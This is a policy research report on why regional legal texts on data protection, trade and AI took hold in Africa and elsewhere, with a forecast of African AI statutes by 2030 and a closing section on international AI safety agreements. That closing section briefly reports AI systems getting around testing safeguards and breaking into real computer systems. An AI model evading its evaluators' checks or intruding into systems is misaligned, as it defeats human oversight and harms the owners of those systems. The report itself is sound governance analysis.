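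The ASEAN guide probably contributed little to Vietnam's AI law. VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*, from the state news agency, reports the technology minister's principle that AI is a support tool and that humans keep final responsibility in critical social matters. The ASEAN guide also calls for human-centred AI, but so do most AI texts, so the similarity is not evidence of borrowing. The EU's act, unlike the guide, offered drafters ready-made definitions, risk classes and duties for companies.

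Viet Nam's AI law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, and companies must classify their own systems before deploying them. Providers must mark AI-generated images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam artificial intelligence law foundation and outlook* (2026) explains that the law leaves the details of its transparency rules to a government decree. The law is in force, but systems already in use before March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health care, education and finance.

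No other ASEAN member had a comprehensive binding AI law when Viet Nam's took effect, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why Southeast Asia's First AI Law Matters Now*. Singapore still relies mainly on voluntary frameworks, though in 2024 it banned deepfakes of candidates during elections. Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines were working on bills by the end of 2025.

Two years after ASEAN published its nonbinding AI guide, one of the ten states that were members at publication had a comprehensive AI law. About the same share of ECOWAS states had data statutes two years after ECOWAS adopted its binding act. One enactment in each region is too little evidence to distinguish the effects of binding and nonbinding texts, but the comparison suggests that a slow start is a poor indicator of whether a text is binding.

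### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Five signatories must ratify the treaty, including at least three of the organisation's 46 member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period.

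The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The EU, Britain and the United States all signed on the day the treaty opened for signature, but only the EU had ratified it, 20 months later on 15 May 2026. No African state had signed, though African governments can join once the treaty is in force.

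The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from members of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member. Its member states cannot supply those three for now, because the Council of the European Union concluded in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that the EU has exclusive power to join the treaty and that only the EU should become a party. The three must therefore come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed. If four signatories, including three of those 15, all ratified in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

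The EU wants 27 votes in the treaty's Conference of the Parties, one for each of its members. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose letting the member states join as well. This fallback would not make the treaty enter into force any sooner, because the Conference adopts its voting rules only after that happens.

The adoption rate for signatories is low:

- The 20 signatories that had not ratified had waited for between four months and just over two years, or 32.8 years in total.
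- The EU waited 1.7 years before it ratified.
- The total is about 34.5 signatory-years, and 1 ÷ 34.5 ≈ 0.029, or 2.9% a year.

This is close to the 3.3% for the Malabo Convention, but the comparison makes the European treaty look better than it should because the Malabo figure includes states that never signed. However, one ratification is too few to support a forecast, and the Malabo Convention had none at the same age.

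The Council of Europe's AI convention applies in full to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 requires each party to address the risks of their AI, but lets it choose between applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them and taking other appropriate measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations, and Ukraine that it will take other measures, so AI developers in different countries could face quite different rules under the same treaty. National security activities are outside the treaty's scope.

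This flexibility lets states join while giving up less sovereignty, but it did not produce quick ratifications. The first came from the EU, which had little left to change. It will carry out the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law, and declared that the Act will cover its duties concerning companies. Most Malabo parties with a data statute had likewise passed it before joining. However, some of the EU rules that implement the convention were not yet being applied, because the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules two months after ratifying.

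### How much legal form mattered

Legal form affected how quickly rules became law more than how soon national regulators were ready. The AI Act became law in 27 countries on one day, which no treaty or model law could have done. From August 2024 to June 2026, EU states designated both kinds of authority the Act requires at a rate of about 20% a year, more than twice the 8.5% rate at which ECOWAS members passed data statutes under their own binding act.

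Part of that gap comes from how much work each government had to do, not from legal form. An EU government only had to assign powers under rules that already applied, often to an agency that already had staff and a budget, while an ECOWAS government had to write the rules and create the agency. The Commission's power to take governments to court may have helped too, but it was not enough on its own, since two-thirds of EU states were still late ten months after the deadline.

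The convention and the ASEAN guide give even less support to the idea that making a regional text binding leads to national law. After two years, the convention was not yet binding on anyone. The guide preceded one statute, Viet Nam's, but probably did not cause it. As with Africa's data protection laws, the text that most influenced Viet Nam's law was a European one that did not legally bind the national legislature.

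ECOWAS is planning an AI framework and could issue it as a regulation, which would be the closest African equivalent to the AI Act. Each government would still have to name and fund an authority.

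## What separates the texts that took hold

The regional texts that changed African governments' behavior offered a reward for joining or a penalty for staying out. Whether a text was legally binding made much less difference. The table compares the cases on features that might explain their results.

The entries for breadth and sovereignty cost are rough judgements. An adoption is the main national step that a text called for, which is ratification for a treaty and usually a statute for other texts. For data texts, the last column counts states with a published penalty. For texts in other fields, it counts the nearest equivalent.

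| Text | Legal form | Breadth | Sovereignty cost | Gain or penalty | Support | Deadline or review | First 15 adoptions | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malabo Convention, 2014 | Treaty | Wide | Low | None | Little | None that works | 8.9 years | 2 of 20 parties |
| ECOWAS data act, 2010 | Binding act | Narrow | Low | None | Paid drafting | Disputed deadline, no review | Not reached: 9 new laws in 16 years | 2 of 15 members |
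| EAC, SADC and ECCAS data texts, 2010–2013 | Voluntary | Narrow | Very low | Slight | Paid drafting | None | 10 to 13 years | 6 of 26 members |
| Free trade agreement, 2018 | Treaty | Wide | Medium | Market access | Own secretariat | Launch dates | Under 11 months | 25 of 50 parties apply its tariffs |
| Medicines model law, 2016 | Voluntary | Narrow | Low | None | Drafters, training | Target only | Not reached by 2021: at least 10 | 3 of 10 have a strong regulator |
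| FATF standards | Voluntary | Narrow | High | Grey list | Some training | Inspections, deadlines | Nearly every state has a law | 8 of 12 listed states left the list |
| Continental AI Strategy, 2024 | Voluntary | Wide | Very low | None | Planned | Review in 2027 | No comprehensive law found | None |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Directly binding | Wide | High | Court action possible | Existing agencies | Fixed deadlines | 27 states on one day | No known fine |
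| ASEAN guide, 2024 | Voluntary | Wide | Very low | None | Little | None | 1 law in 10 states | Too early |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Treaty | Wide | Medium | None | Little | Not yet in force | 1 ratification | None |

### Six treaties from one summit

The cases in the table differ in date and subject as well as design. The AU's June 2014 summit in Malabo allows a cleaner comparison because the same heads of state adopted six treaties there on one day. *Examining the Legal Instruments of the Malabo 2014 Conference* (Kabando, 2023) lists how many states had signed and ratified each treaty almost nine years later.

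| Treaty | Signed, May 2023 | Ratified, May 2023 | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers for the Pan-African Parliament | 23 | 14 | 15 (October 2024) |
| Malabo Convention | 18 | 14 | About 20 (2026) |
| Local government charter | 18 | 8 | None found |
| Cross-border cooperation | 18 | 6 | None found |
| African Monetary Fund | 12 | 1 or 2 | None found |
| Criminal powers for a planned African court | 15 | 0 | 1 |

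The count of eight for the local government charter is doubtful. The African Union says the charter entered into force in January 2019, which would normally require more than eight ratifications.

Signatures varied by a factor of less than two, while ratifications ranged from none to fourteen. The two treaties with the fewest ratifications would have burdened governments the most. One would require money for a new fund. The other would let a court outside the state try people for 14 kinds of crime, in competition with the International Criminal Court, to which 33 AU members already belong. Legalbrief's *Angola becomes first AU state to ratify Malabo Protocol* reports that fourteen more states must ratify before that court can exist. The protocol gives serving heads of state immunity, so fear of prosecution while in office cannot explain the reluctance to ratify.

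The Pan-African Parliament protocol does not fit this pattern. It would give legislative powers to a parliament that can now only advise, which looks like a large concession by governments. Zhizhi, Abah and Zhizhi (2026) argue in *The Pan-African Parliament's Unfinished Legislative Mandate and the Sovereignty Challenge* that governments deliberately hold back ratification as leverage, while still sending members and paying for the institution. But governments have ratified the protocol about as readily as the Malabo Convention, which nobody regards as a serious threat to sovereignty. The protocol was ahead at first, with three ratifications by May 2016, according to New Vision's *Ten countries approve legislative powers for African Parliament* (2016), when the Malabo Convention had none.

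The protocol's threshold of 28 ratifications kept it out of force. With the Malabo Convention's threshold of fifteen, it would have taken effect by late 2024. Some governments may have deliberately withheld ratification, as Zhizhi and colleagues describe, but ordinary neglect would produce the same numbers.

### Sovereignty cost

Political scientists usually study ratification with event-history analysis, a more developed form of the adoption rate. They follow each state year by year from the date a treaty opens until the state joins. They estimate how much each feature of the state or the treaty raises or lowers the state's chance of joining in a given year.

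The method gives different results for Africa and the Americas when applied to the fifteen human rights agreements that the AU (with its predecessor) and the Organization of American States have adopted. In the Americas, the benefits that democratic and democratizing governments expected from joining played an important part. They did not in Africa, where the control that a treaty's design would take from a government and the state's power relative to other members mattered more.

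One possible reason is that experts shape AU treaties, while governments lead the drafting in the Americas. African governments may therefore weigh the burdens of a treaty only after they have adopted it. However, the analysis pools all the treaties and leaves much of the variation between them unexplained.

The existing African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights shows the effect of sovereignty cost within a single institution. A state that has ratified the court's protocol can make a separate declaration that lets individuals and non-governmental organisations bring cases against it directly. Amnesty International's *As it turns 20, the African Court needs more support* (2026) counts 21 AU members that have not ratified the protocol, which leaves 34 that have. Only seven of those 34 accept direct cases, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *African states urged to strengthen support for continental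 human rights court*.

At least eleven states have at some time made the declaration accepting direct cases, and at least four later withdrew it. *International courts and sovereignty politics* (2025) records withdrawals by Rwanda, Côte d'Ivoire, Benin and Tanzania. Inertia could explain some of the missing declarations, but not the withdrawals, which are the strongest single piece of evidence that loss of sovereignty matters.

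Texts that require less of governments do not always take effect faster. The African Youth Charter, adopted in 2006, took three years to enter into force and reached its 43rd ratification in July 2026, according to the African Union. The Malabo Convention also reduces a government's control only slightly, yet it took almost nine years to enter into force. A 2024 protocol on nationality and statelessness is at the other extreme, because it affects a state's power to decide who its citizens are. After two years it had no signatures or ratifications, BONews (2026) reports.

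The finding about power fits the Malabo Convention well, since Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa are all outside it. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa still enforce their own data laws.

### Rewards, penalties and outside checks

Gain and penalty have the best record of the eight predictors. Governments rushed to ratify the trade agreement but not the free movement protocol of the same year. Mozambique rewrote its money-laundering law after being grey-listed, but it still has no data law, though the Malabo Convention obliges it to have one.

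The main exception is the African Medicines Agency's treaty, which gained ratifications fairly quickly with lobbying but without market access or a penalty. There is no sign in these cases that lobbying produces enforcement.

Governments also seem to respond to pressure only as far as outsiders check their compliance. Half the parties to the trade agreement have yet to apply its tariffs, whereas FATF kept South Africa on the grey list until prosecutions rose.

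Deadlines and reporting duties achieve little when missing them has no consequences. In the World Bank paper *Regulating Data Protection and Cybersecurity in Africa*, Chen, Daza Jaller and Begazo (2023) report that ECOWAS members had two years to carry out the 2010 data act. The act itself sets no date for legislating, so the two-year deadline is open to dispute, but nearly all the states that did not already have a law missed it. Most EU governments also missed the deadline for naming their AI authorities.

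The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, which the AU adopted in January 2007, is the clearest test of review without a penalty. Each party must report every two years on the laws and other measures it has taken. The AU Commission then combines the reports for the heads of state, who are supposed to act on them. Engel (2019), in *The 2007 African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, found that twelve national reports were due by October 2016, but Togo submitted the first one in late 2017. The Commission was also late, since it had written guidelines for the reports but not the benchmarks the charter called for.

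The charter had also taken five years to collect the fifteen ratifications it needed to take effect. Those first fifteen states took an average of 22 months to ratify after signing, and another two months to deposit their ratifications. As with the Malabo Convention, the delay came before governments had completed their national procedures.

### Legal form and breadth

Little evidence suggests that binding texts take hold more often than voluntary ones, at least when a text needs a national statute. ECOWAS members, whose act was binding, passed data laws at about the same rate as SADC members, whose text was voluntary. Published data penalties are less common under the binding act, with two of the 15 states that belonged to ECOWAS in 2010 having one (13%), compared with six of the 26 states covered by the three voluntary texts (23%). With so few penalties, the gap could easily be chance,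 but it is the opposite of what would be expected if a legal duty led to enforcement.

The medicines agency's treaty spread faster than the medicines model law, but it required less of governments. The EU AI Act is the only case where legal form clearly mattered, and even there governments were slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act.

The breadth of a text is the weakest predictor of whether it takes hold. The trade agreement covers far more subjects than most AU treaties and was among the fastest to enter into force, while the nationality protocol covers one subject and has made no progress. The democracy charter, which deals with elections, courts, coups and public administration, took five years to reach fifteen ratifications, four years fewer than the Malabo Convention. A broad text may slow a ministry that has to consult other ministries, as Chatham House suggested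 for the Malabo Convention, but other features easily outweigh this.

### Money, staff and a sponsor inside government

Money and skills matter more for running a regulator than for passing a law. Burkina Faso and Niger, among the poorest countries in the world, both have data laws. Chen and colleagues explain that many African governments cannot afford an independent data protection authority, so they start by placing the regulator inside an existing body, as in Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda. Nigeria's regulator has since fined large companies, so starting this way did not prevent enforcement there.

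Enforcement can be weak for reasons other than a lack of money, as in Morocco. The country's data protection law took effect in 2009, and its functioning data protection authority received 429 complaints in the first half of 2020. Chen and colleagues found that by early 2022 the authority had issued warnings but no sanctions. Moroccan lawyers told them that most local companies did not fully comply and were often unaware of the penalties.

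In nearly every success, a body inside government wanted the law. Finance ministries wanted the money-laundering statutes and regulators wanted the medicines law, while Kenya's AI bill has the support of a senator but not of the technology ministry. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody has counted the bills that failed despite having such a sponsor.

Pressure from outside government can take much longer to work. Ethiopia hosts the AU but took fifteen years to ratify its protocol on women's rights, the Maputo Protocol. *A non-event*, a study based on interviews and archives in Addis Ababa, traces how the government repeatedly declined to ratify. It examines the usual explanations for why states join human rights treaties: donor pressure, the wish for legitimacy, the openness of the political system and agreement with the treaty's values. Women's movements grew in those years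 while the space for independent organisations shrank. In 2018, after a crisis in government had opened the way to reform, Ethiopia ratified quietly and with a long list of reservations, which are formal statements that a state does not accept particular provisions.

Ethiopia was slow to join a successful treaty, the Maputo Protocol. The protocol entered into force in under two and a half years, and the Central African Republic became its 46th party in July 2025, according to StopVAW's *Central African Republic* (2025). A text can therefore take hold quickly across the continent even if particular countries take decades to join. Ratification counts also don't distinguish states with many reservations from states with none.

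### Type of government

Statistical studies disagree about whether democracy matters, probably because they examine different kinds of treaty. The pooled analysis of human rights agreements found no advantage for democracies in Africa, but two studies of the African Court found that governments in transition were more willing to join.

Kopp (2020), in *Networks, Institutions, and Human Security in Africa*, analysed 54 states from 1998 to 2013, during which 26 of them joined the court. Kopp's regime scores in this sample ran from about −1.3 (most autocratic) to 1.4 (most democratic). In the model that controls for how securely leaders hold office, the coefficients are 0.350 for the score and −1.312 for its square, so the likelihood of membership peaks near the middle of the scale.

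- For a state at 0, both terms are zero.
- For a state at −1, they add up to −0.350 − 1.312 = −1.662, and e^1.662 ≈ 5.3.
- For a state at 1, they add up to 0.350 − 1.312 = −0.962, and e^0.962 ≈ 2.6.

With other factors equal, the odds that a middle-ranking state belonged to the court were about five times those of the autocratic state and two and a half times those of the democratic one. The odds rose by about 60% with each step up a three-point scale of how orderly changes of leader are. Kopp's explanation is that a new democratic government with some prospect of staying in office uses the court to constrain its successors.

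The effects are probably less certain than they look, because Kopp records a state as a member in the year it joins and every year after. A government that joined in 2000 therefore supplies fourteen observations of one choice.

Zschirnt (2018), in *Locking In Human Rights in Africa*, reaches a similar conclusion through a separate analysis and also finds that compliance costs, legal traditions and regional dynamics have significant effects. *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization* finds the same tendency among new democracies worldwide. The most likely explanation is that the type of government matters when a treaty can constrain later rulers, which a court can do and most AU texts cannot.

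The democracy charter fits this reading because it had almost no means of constraining anyone. Engel compared the first fifteen states to ratify it with those that had not signed by January 2012, using Freedom House ratings, which run from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free). The two groups differed by only about 0.4 points on both political rights and civil liberties. Ethiopia, rated 5 on both, was the second state to deposit its ratification. Cape Verde, rated 1 on both, signed in 2012 and ratified only in October 2023, according to AfricanLII.

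### Whether richer states legislate anyway

The evidence on statutes mostly contradicts the view that these features matter little because richer and better-connected states pass technology laws whatever their region does. Wealth per person was a significant predictor of African Court membership in only one of Kopp's five models. Namibia and Libya, among the richer African countries by income per person, have no data protection law, while Burkina Faso, Chad and Niger have one.

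Quality of government is only a slightly better guide. Chen and colleagues compared the strength of African countries' digital laws with World Bank governance ratings. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between data protection laws and regulatory quality was 0.25, which chance could easily produce with 27 countries. The correlations for cybersecurity and cybercrime laws, between 0.44 and 0.55, are harder to attribute to chance. But they leave about 70% or more of the variation unexplained, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of cause is unclear.

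A stronger version of the objection is that governments may copy a worldwide trend regardless of income, as the rise in data laws after 2020 among states without a regional text suggests. Greenleaf and Cottier (2020), in *Comparing African Data Privacy Laws*, found no distinctively African elements in the 32 African laws they examined. If a bloc's members are following Europe anyway, it hardly matters whether the bloc adopts a binding act or a model law, which would explain why legal form made so little difference.

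The size of a country's economy predicts penalties much better than it predicts statutes. Seven of the eight states with a published data penalty are among Africa's fifteen largest economies, and the eighth is Eswatini. If eight states were drawn at random from the AU's 55 members, seven or more would be in the top fifteen about once in 5,000 draws.

That figure overstates the case, since the pattern emerged only after the penalties were known, and journalists and law firms watch large markets more closely. Still, a regulator in Lagos or Nairobi has more large companies to investigate, and those companies have more to lose by leaving. Size alone is not enough, because Egypt, Algeria and Morocco have some of Africa's largest economies and no known penalties.

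### Few cases and overlapping causes

With ten rows in the table and eight candidate predictors, no statistical method could separate the predictors' effects. The successful texts also combined several advantages. FATF has a penalty, deadlines, foreign inspectors and finance ministries that take its demands seriously. The trade agreement had market access, prestige and an unfinished text.

The failures help separate some of these causes. The democracy charter shows that governments may not act on a reporting duty that carries no penalty, and the medicines model law shows that results can be slow even when officials are willing and legal help is free. No case has a penalty without outside inspection, so it is unclear whether a penalty would work alone.

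The choice of cases creates a further bias. Most AU decisions and treaties leave little trace in the research literature, and the texts that researchers have tracked are probably more successful than the rest. Sovereignty cost is also easy to rate as high once a treaty is known to have failed, and nobody has rated these texts without knowing their outcomes.

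## How many African states will enforce an AI law by 2030

By the end of 2030, about seven African states will probably have a dedicated AI statute, and about one will have enforced one. The plausible ranges are three to fourteen states with a statute and zero to three that have enforced one. Readers who doubt an input can replace it and redo the estimate with a calculator.

A dedicated AI statute here means an act of parliament, in force, that places duties on people who develop or use AI in more than one industry. An act that only creates an agency or funds research does not count. Neither does Japan's 2025 act, which Buza and Taha list among Asia's comprehensive AI laws, because it imposes no obligations on AI providers. A statute counts as enforced if it passes the same three tests as a data protection law, one of which is a published penalty or binding order.

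### Two rates and what they predict

The starting rates for this forecast come from the Malabo Convention and the ECOWAS data act. AU members joined the convention at a rate of about 3.3% a year. ECOWAS members without a data statute passed one at a rate of 8.5% a year.

If a state acts at a yearly rate r, its chance of acting within four years, almost exactly the time left, is 1 − e^(−4r). The term e^(−4r) is the chance that it has not acted by then.

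- At the Malabo rate, 4 × 0.033 = 0.132 and e^(−0.132) ≈ 0.876. The chance of acting is 12.4%, and 55 × 0.124 ≈ 7 states.
- At the ECOWAS rate, 4 × 0.085 = 0.34 and e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.712. The chance of acting is 28.8%, and 55 × 0.288 ≈ 16 states.

Neither class is a perfect match. Ratifying a treaty takes less drafting than writing an AI law, so even the Malabo rate could be too high. But governments had little reason to hurry over Malabo, and they are paying much more attention to AI.

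Asia is a rough check because some of its governments have already passed AI laws. Buza and Taha describe three, in South Korea, Japan and Viet Nam. Asia has about 48 states, so three laws in the two years to July 2026 is a rate of about 3% of states a year (3 ÷ 96), or 2% without Japan's. Buza and Taha may have left out other Asian laws, but this rate is much closer to the Malabo rate than to the ECOWAS one.

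### Testing the rates against two years without a law

The Continental AI Strategy is now more than two years old, so the rates can be checked against what has happened since. None of the nine African countries in Buza and Taha's survey had a comprehensive AI law by July 2026. Nine states over two years make 18 state-years. The chance of seeing no law over that many state-years was e^(−0.033 × 18) ≈ 55% at the Malabo rate and 22% at the ECOWAS rate.

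This is mild evidence for Malabo's slower rate. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now put about 72% on it (55 ÷ (55 + 22), using unrounded figures). The expected number of statutes would fall only from eleven to nine.

Using the whole continent makes the test much harsher. The Future of Privacy Forum, in a review that TechCabal dates to March 2026, found no AI-specific law on high-risk systems anywhere in Africa. Africa's 55 states had about 91 state-years between July 2024 and March 2026 in which to pass one. Over that many state-years, the chance of seeing no law would be 5% at the Malabo rate and less than one in 2,000 at the ECOWAS rate.

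If the rate were constant and states decided independently, as the formula assumes, that result would rule out the faster rate and cast doubt on the slower one. In practice, African texts have usually started slowly and governments watch the same few examples abroad, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. A fairer comparison is with what older texts produced at the same age, between about two and a half and six and a half years after adoption.

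- Malabo had one party at the start of that period. Eight of the other 54 states then deposited ratifications, from Mauritius in March 2018 to Congo-Brazzaville in October 2020, by the dates on the African Union's list. That is 15%, or about eight states out of 55.
- The four regional data texts had led to three new statutes after two years, leaving 32 states without one. Eight of the 32 legislated in the next four years. (Three states belonged to two blocs and count twice.) That is 25%, or about 14 states out of 55.

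AI law has begun more like the Malabo Convention than like the data texts, which supports an estimate near the lower figure. The number could still be lower. If each state had a constant 1.5% chance of legislating each year, the chance of seeing no law after 91 state-years would be about one in four, and only three states would legislate by the end of 2030. The low end of the three-to-fourteen range is based on this rate, and the high end is based on the record of the data texts.

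### Counting the bills

A forecast can also start from the bills. The odds in this table are judgements, and readers are free to change them.

| Country | Stage in late 2026 | Chance of a statute in force by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Final drafting | 60% |
| Morocco | One bill in each chamber | 55% |
| Ethiopia | Draft law | 50% |
| Ghana | Draft, not yet in parliament at last report | 45% |
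| Nigeria | Several bills, none passed | 40% |
| Zimbabwe | Proposed in the national strategy | 35% |
| Kenya | Committee wants the bill shelved | 30% |
| Namibia | Reported to be working on a law | 30% |
| South Africa | Policy to be finished first | 25% |

These odds add up to 3.7 statutes. The other 46 states would mostly have to start from nothing, so half the Malabo rate seems generous enough for them. That gives each a 6.4% chance, which adds 2.9 statutes. The total is 6.6, or about seven. This matches the Malabo figure, but the match is weak evidence because the odds are guesses. Even if all nine governments in the table succeeded, the total would reach only 12. Getting to 16 would take many laws from countries with no known bill.

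Egypt has made the most progress recently. On 3 November, *Egypt Intends to Issue a Dedicated AI Law* (El-Sayed, 2026) reported that work on the final wording was under way. For now, Egypt relies on existing laws, including a 2022 act on non-bank financial technology that covers the use of AI to process consumers' data. Three weeks after that report, a member of parliament was still asking for faster action, at least on AI in government offices (Shorouk News, *MP Osama Madkour Calls for Faster Passage of Comprehensive Legislation*, 2026).

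Nigeria shows why to be cautious about reports that an AI law is close to approval. In January 2026, NextBillion's *Nigeria Moves to Approve Landmark Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reported that approval was near. Six months later, Buza and Taha found several bills but no law. Adaramola notes that an earlier Nigerian AI bill, from 2021, never made it through parliament. The current National Assembly's term ends in mid-2027, and bills still pending then will generally have to start again.

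Parliaments are not always the obstacle, since three of them passed cybersecurity laws between June and August 2026. Ethiopia's House approved a proclamation on protecting key infrastructure in June (allAfrica, *House Approves Cybersecurity, Revised Customs Proclamations*, 2026). Angola's parliament passed its law on 12 August by 104 votes to 56, with fines on companies of up to 500 times the minimum wage for serious offences (allAfrica, *Angola Adopts Cybersecurity Law*, 2026). Senegal's passed a law on 20 August that lets the authorities require exposed organisations to insure themselves against attacks (allAfrica, *L'Assemblée renforce le cadre juridique contre les cybermenaces*, 2026).

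Angola's president introduced the country's bill, and Senegal's was also a government bill. This is why Egypt, Ethiopia and Ghana, where the government is drafting the law, get better odds than Kenya, where a senator is drafting it.

### From statutes to penalties

Eight of Africa's 46 data protection statutes, or 17%, have led to a published penalty or binding order. At that rate, about 1.2 of seven AI statutes would be enforced, or about 2.8 of 16.

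If African states enforce AI statutes at the same yearly rate as data statutes, seven AI statutes would produce about 0.6 enforced laws by the end of 2030. Eight states have issued a penalty under a data statute, all for the first time in 2022 or later. Counting the states that had a statute and no penalty in each year from 2022 to 2026 gives about 184 state-years, so the rate is 8 ÷ 184 ≈ 4.3% a year. AI statutes that arrive evenly over the next four years will be two years old on average at the end of 2030, which gives each about an 8% chance of enforcement, and 7 × 0.08 ≈ 0.6. Using the overall share of data statutes enforced so far would be too optimistic, because some of those statutes are more than twenty years old.

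New laws also tend to have waiting periods, as in Viet Nam and the EU. If an African state passed an AI act in 2029 with a two-year transition, even a willing regulator could not issue a fine under it by 2030.

However, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, all in the table of likely legislators, already have regulators that fine organisations. An AI act that gave enforcement to one of these regulators would avoid much of the usual delay.

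### What is different this time

The older texts were about other subjects in other years, so the 0.6 needs adjusting for changes since then.

The EU gives drafters a complete AI statute to copy, much as its 1995 directive did for data protection. But it gives them less reason to copy quickly, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the adequacy decisions that reward countries for good data laws. The EU will therefore probably influence the content of African AI laws more than their timing.

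Donor money is going mainly to AI strategies and adoption. Germany is supporting the East African Community's regional AI strategy, according to Tech Hive Advisory, and a Danish agreement with Nigeria on digitalisation and AI includes €12 million of investment. The medicines model law had paid drafters and training and still missed its target by a wide margin. Donor funding therefore doesn't seem to justify adjusting the forecast.

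Public alarm about AI is growing. In early 2026, Kenya's High Court certified a petition demanding a national AI policy framework as urgent, and heads of data protection authorities in 61 countries, six of them African, warned about AI-generated images of real people made without their consent. This alarm may well lead to narrow offences, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes, which would fall outside the definition used here. In data protection, scandals affected whom regulators pursued more than whether parliaments passed laws, so alarm about AI should raise the odds of a penalty a little.

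Governments can also respond to alarm about AI with charters instead of laws. Zimbabwe's Cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles in November (Whitehead, *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*, 2026), and Libya adopted its own in June, along with a strategy of 35 initiatives (Whitehead, *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030*, 2026). In the latest Global Index on Responsible AI, about four-fifths of the measures of AI governance in Africa have no legal framework behind them (Le360, *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns*, 2026).

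Some governments are also slowing regulators down. Nigeria's communications regulator had written a code that would require internet providers to notify it before using AI to manage their networks or deal with customers. In July 2026 the ministry directed that the rules on internet platforms stay unchanged until it had a common national policy. The directive may delay the code.

The Digital Trade Protocol may help eventually, but TechCabal reports that it gives states five years from ratification to align their laws. The protocol is not yet in force, and even if the five years had started when Nigeria approved it in November 2025, they would end only weeks before the end of 2030.

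Together, these changes justify raising the expected number of enforced laws slightly, from 0.6 to about 0.8. If enforcement in one state doesn't affect the others, there is a 45% chance that no state will have enforced a dedicated AI statute, a 36% chance that exactly one will, and about a 5% chance that three or more will. The best single estimate is therefore the median, one, although zero is almost as likely as one or more.

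### If data protection laws count

The answer depends heavily on what counts as an AI law.

| What counts as AI law | Enforced now | Enforced by end of 2030 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI statutes only | 0 | 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Also data protection rules written for AI | None known | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Any data protection statute | 8 | 14 | 10 to 18 |

The middle row covers states whose data protection regime sets specific duties on AI and whose regulator has punished someone for breaking them. Nigeria is closest. Its directive on deploying AI has been in force since September 2025, so only a penalty is missing, and the chance of one by 2030 is perhaps 60%. Kenya has proposed letting people object to decisions made solely by AI. Its regulator issues more than 110 decisions a year and would probably enforce that right soon after parliament passed it, so 50% is reasonable. Angola's draft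 is the most detailed, but it has been in preparation since March 2025, so 35% seems fair. Ghana, Mauritius and Tunisia are also revising their laws, and together with the rest of the continent they might add one state. Dedicated AI statutes might add a little more, which brings the total to about three.

Senegal's data regulator has already stopped a use of AI under ordinary data law. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that it refused an employer's application to record staff attendance by facial recognition and told the employer to find a less intrusive method. A refused permit is not a penalty, but under a generous reading it could count as a binding order, which would make Senegal the ninth state in the last row.

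That row applies the 4.3% yearly rate to the 38 states that have a data statute but no penalty, which gives about six more by 2030. By this measure, a government that fined a school for publishing pupils' photographs would count as enforcing AI law, so the estimate is weak evidence about AI enforcement.

### Events that should change the estimate

Some developments would justify raising it.

- A lender, trading partner or standard-setting body makes market access or finance depend on having an AI law. Nothing else in the African record has moved governments as fast, and it could push the number of statutes past fourteen.
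- Egypt's government sends its bill to parliament in 2027, or Morocco's two chambers agree on a single text. Either would justify odds of about 80% for that country.
- A French-speaking West African state passes an AI act that its neighbours can copy, as they copied Senegal's data law. Members of parliament from Benin, Burkina Faso and Senegal met in Dakar in September to compare their legislation, with ECOWAS and AU development agency staff present, according to allAfrica's *Des parlementaires africains réfléchissent à la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).
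- An AI act gives its powers to a regulator that already issues fines. This would roughly double the chance of a penalty within two years.
- ECOWAS adopts its AI framework as a directly applicable regulation. A binding act that leaves the legislating to members should change the 2030 figure very little.

Others would justify lowering it.

- Kenya's Senate drops the AI bill, as Whitehead reports its committee has recommended. Kenya's odds would fall to perhaps 20%.
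- Nigeria's National Assembly reaches the end of its term in 2027 without passing any of its AI bills.
- Egypt's draft has still not reached parliament by the end of 2027.
- No African state has a dedicated AI statute in force by the end of 2028. At the Malabo rate, two more years would bring three or four statutes, about a year old on average, and the expected number of enforced laws would drop to between 0.1 and 0.2.

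## Lessons for international AI safety agreements

As of December 2026, no treaty on the safety of the most advanced AI models is in force. Governments and companies have signed declarations instead, and the Council of Europe's AI convention still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect. The African record is relevant to most of the choices that designers of a stronger agreement would face, though parts of it apply poorly to a technology controlled by a few companies in a few countries.

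### Where the agreements stand

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration there, which recognised that the most capable models could do serious harm, and promised to study the risks together. In Seoul the following May, ten countries and the EU signed another declaration, and 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable.

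Diplomacy picked up in September 2026, after AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked companies for mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes this as a call for binding oversight, but the call's text does not include the word "binding" or set any dates.

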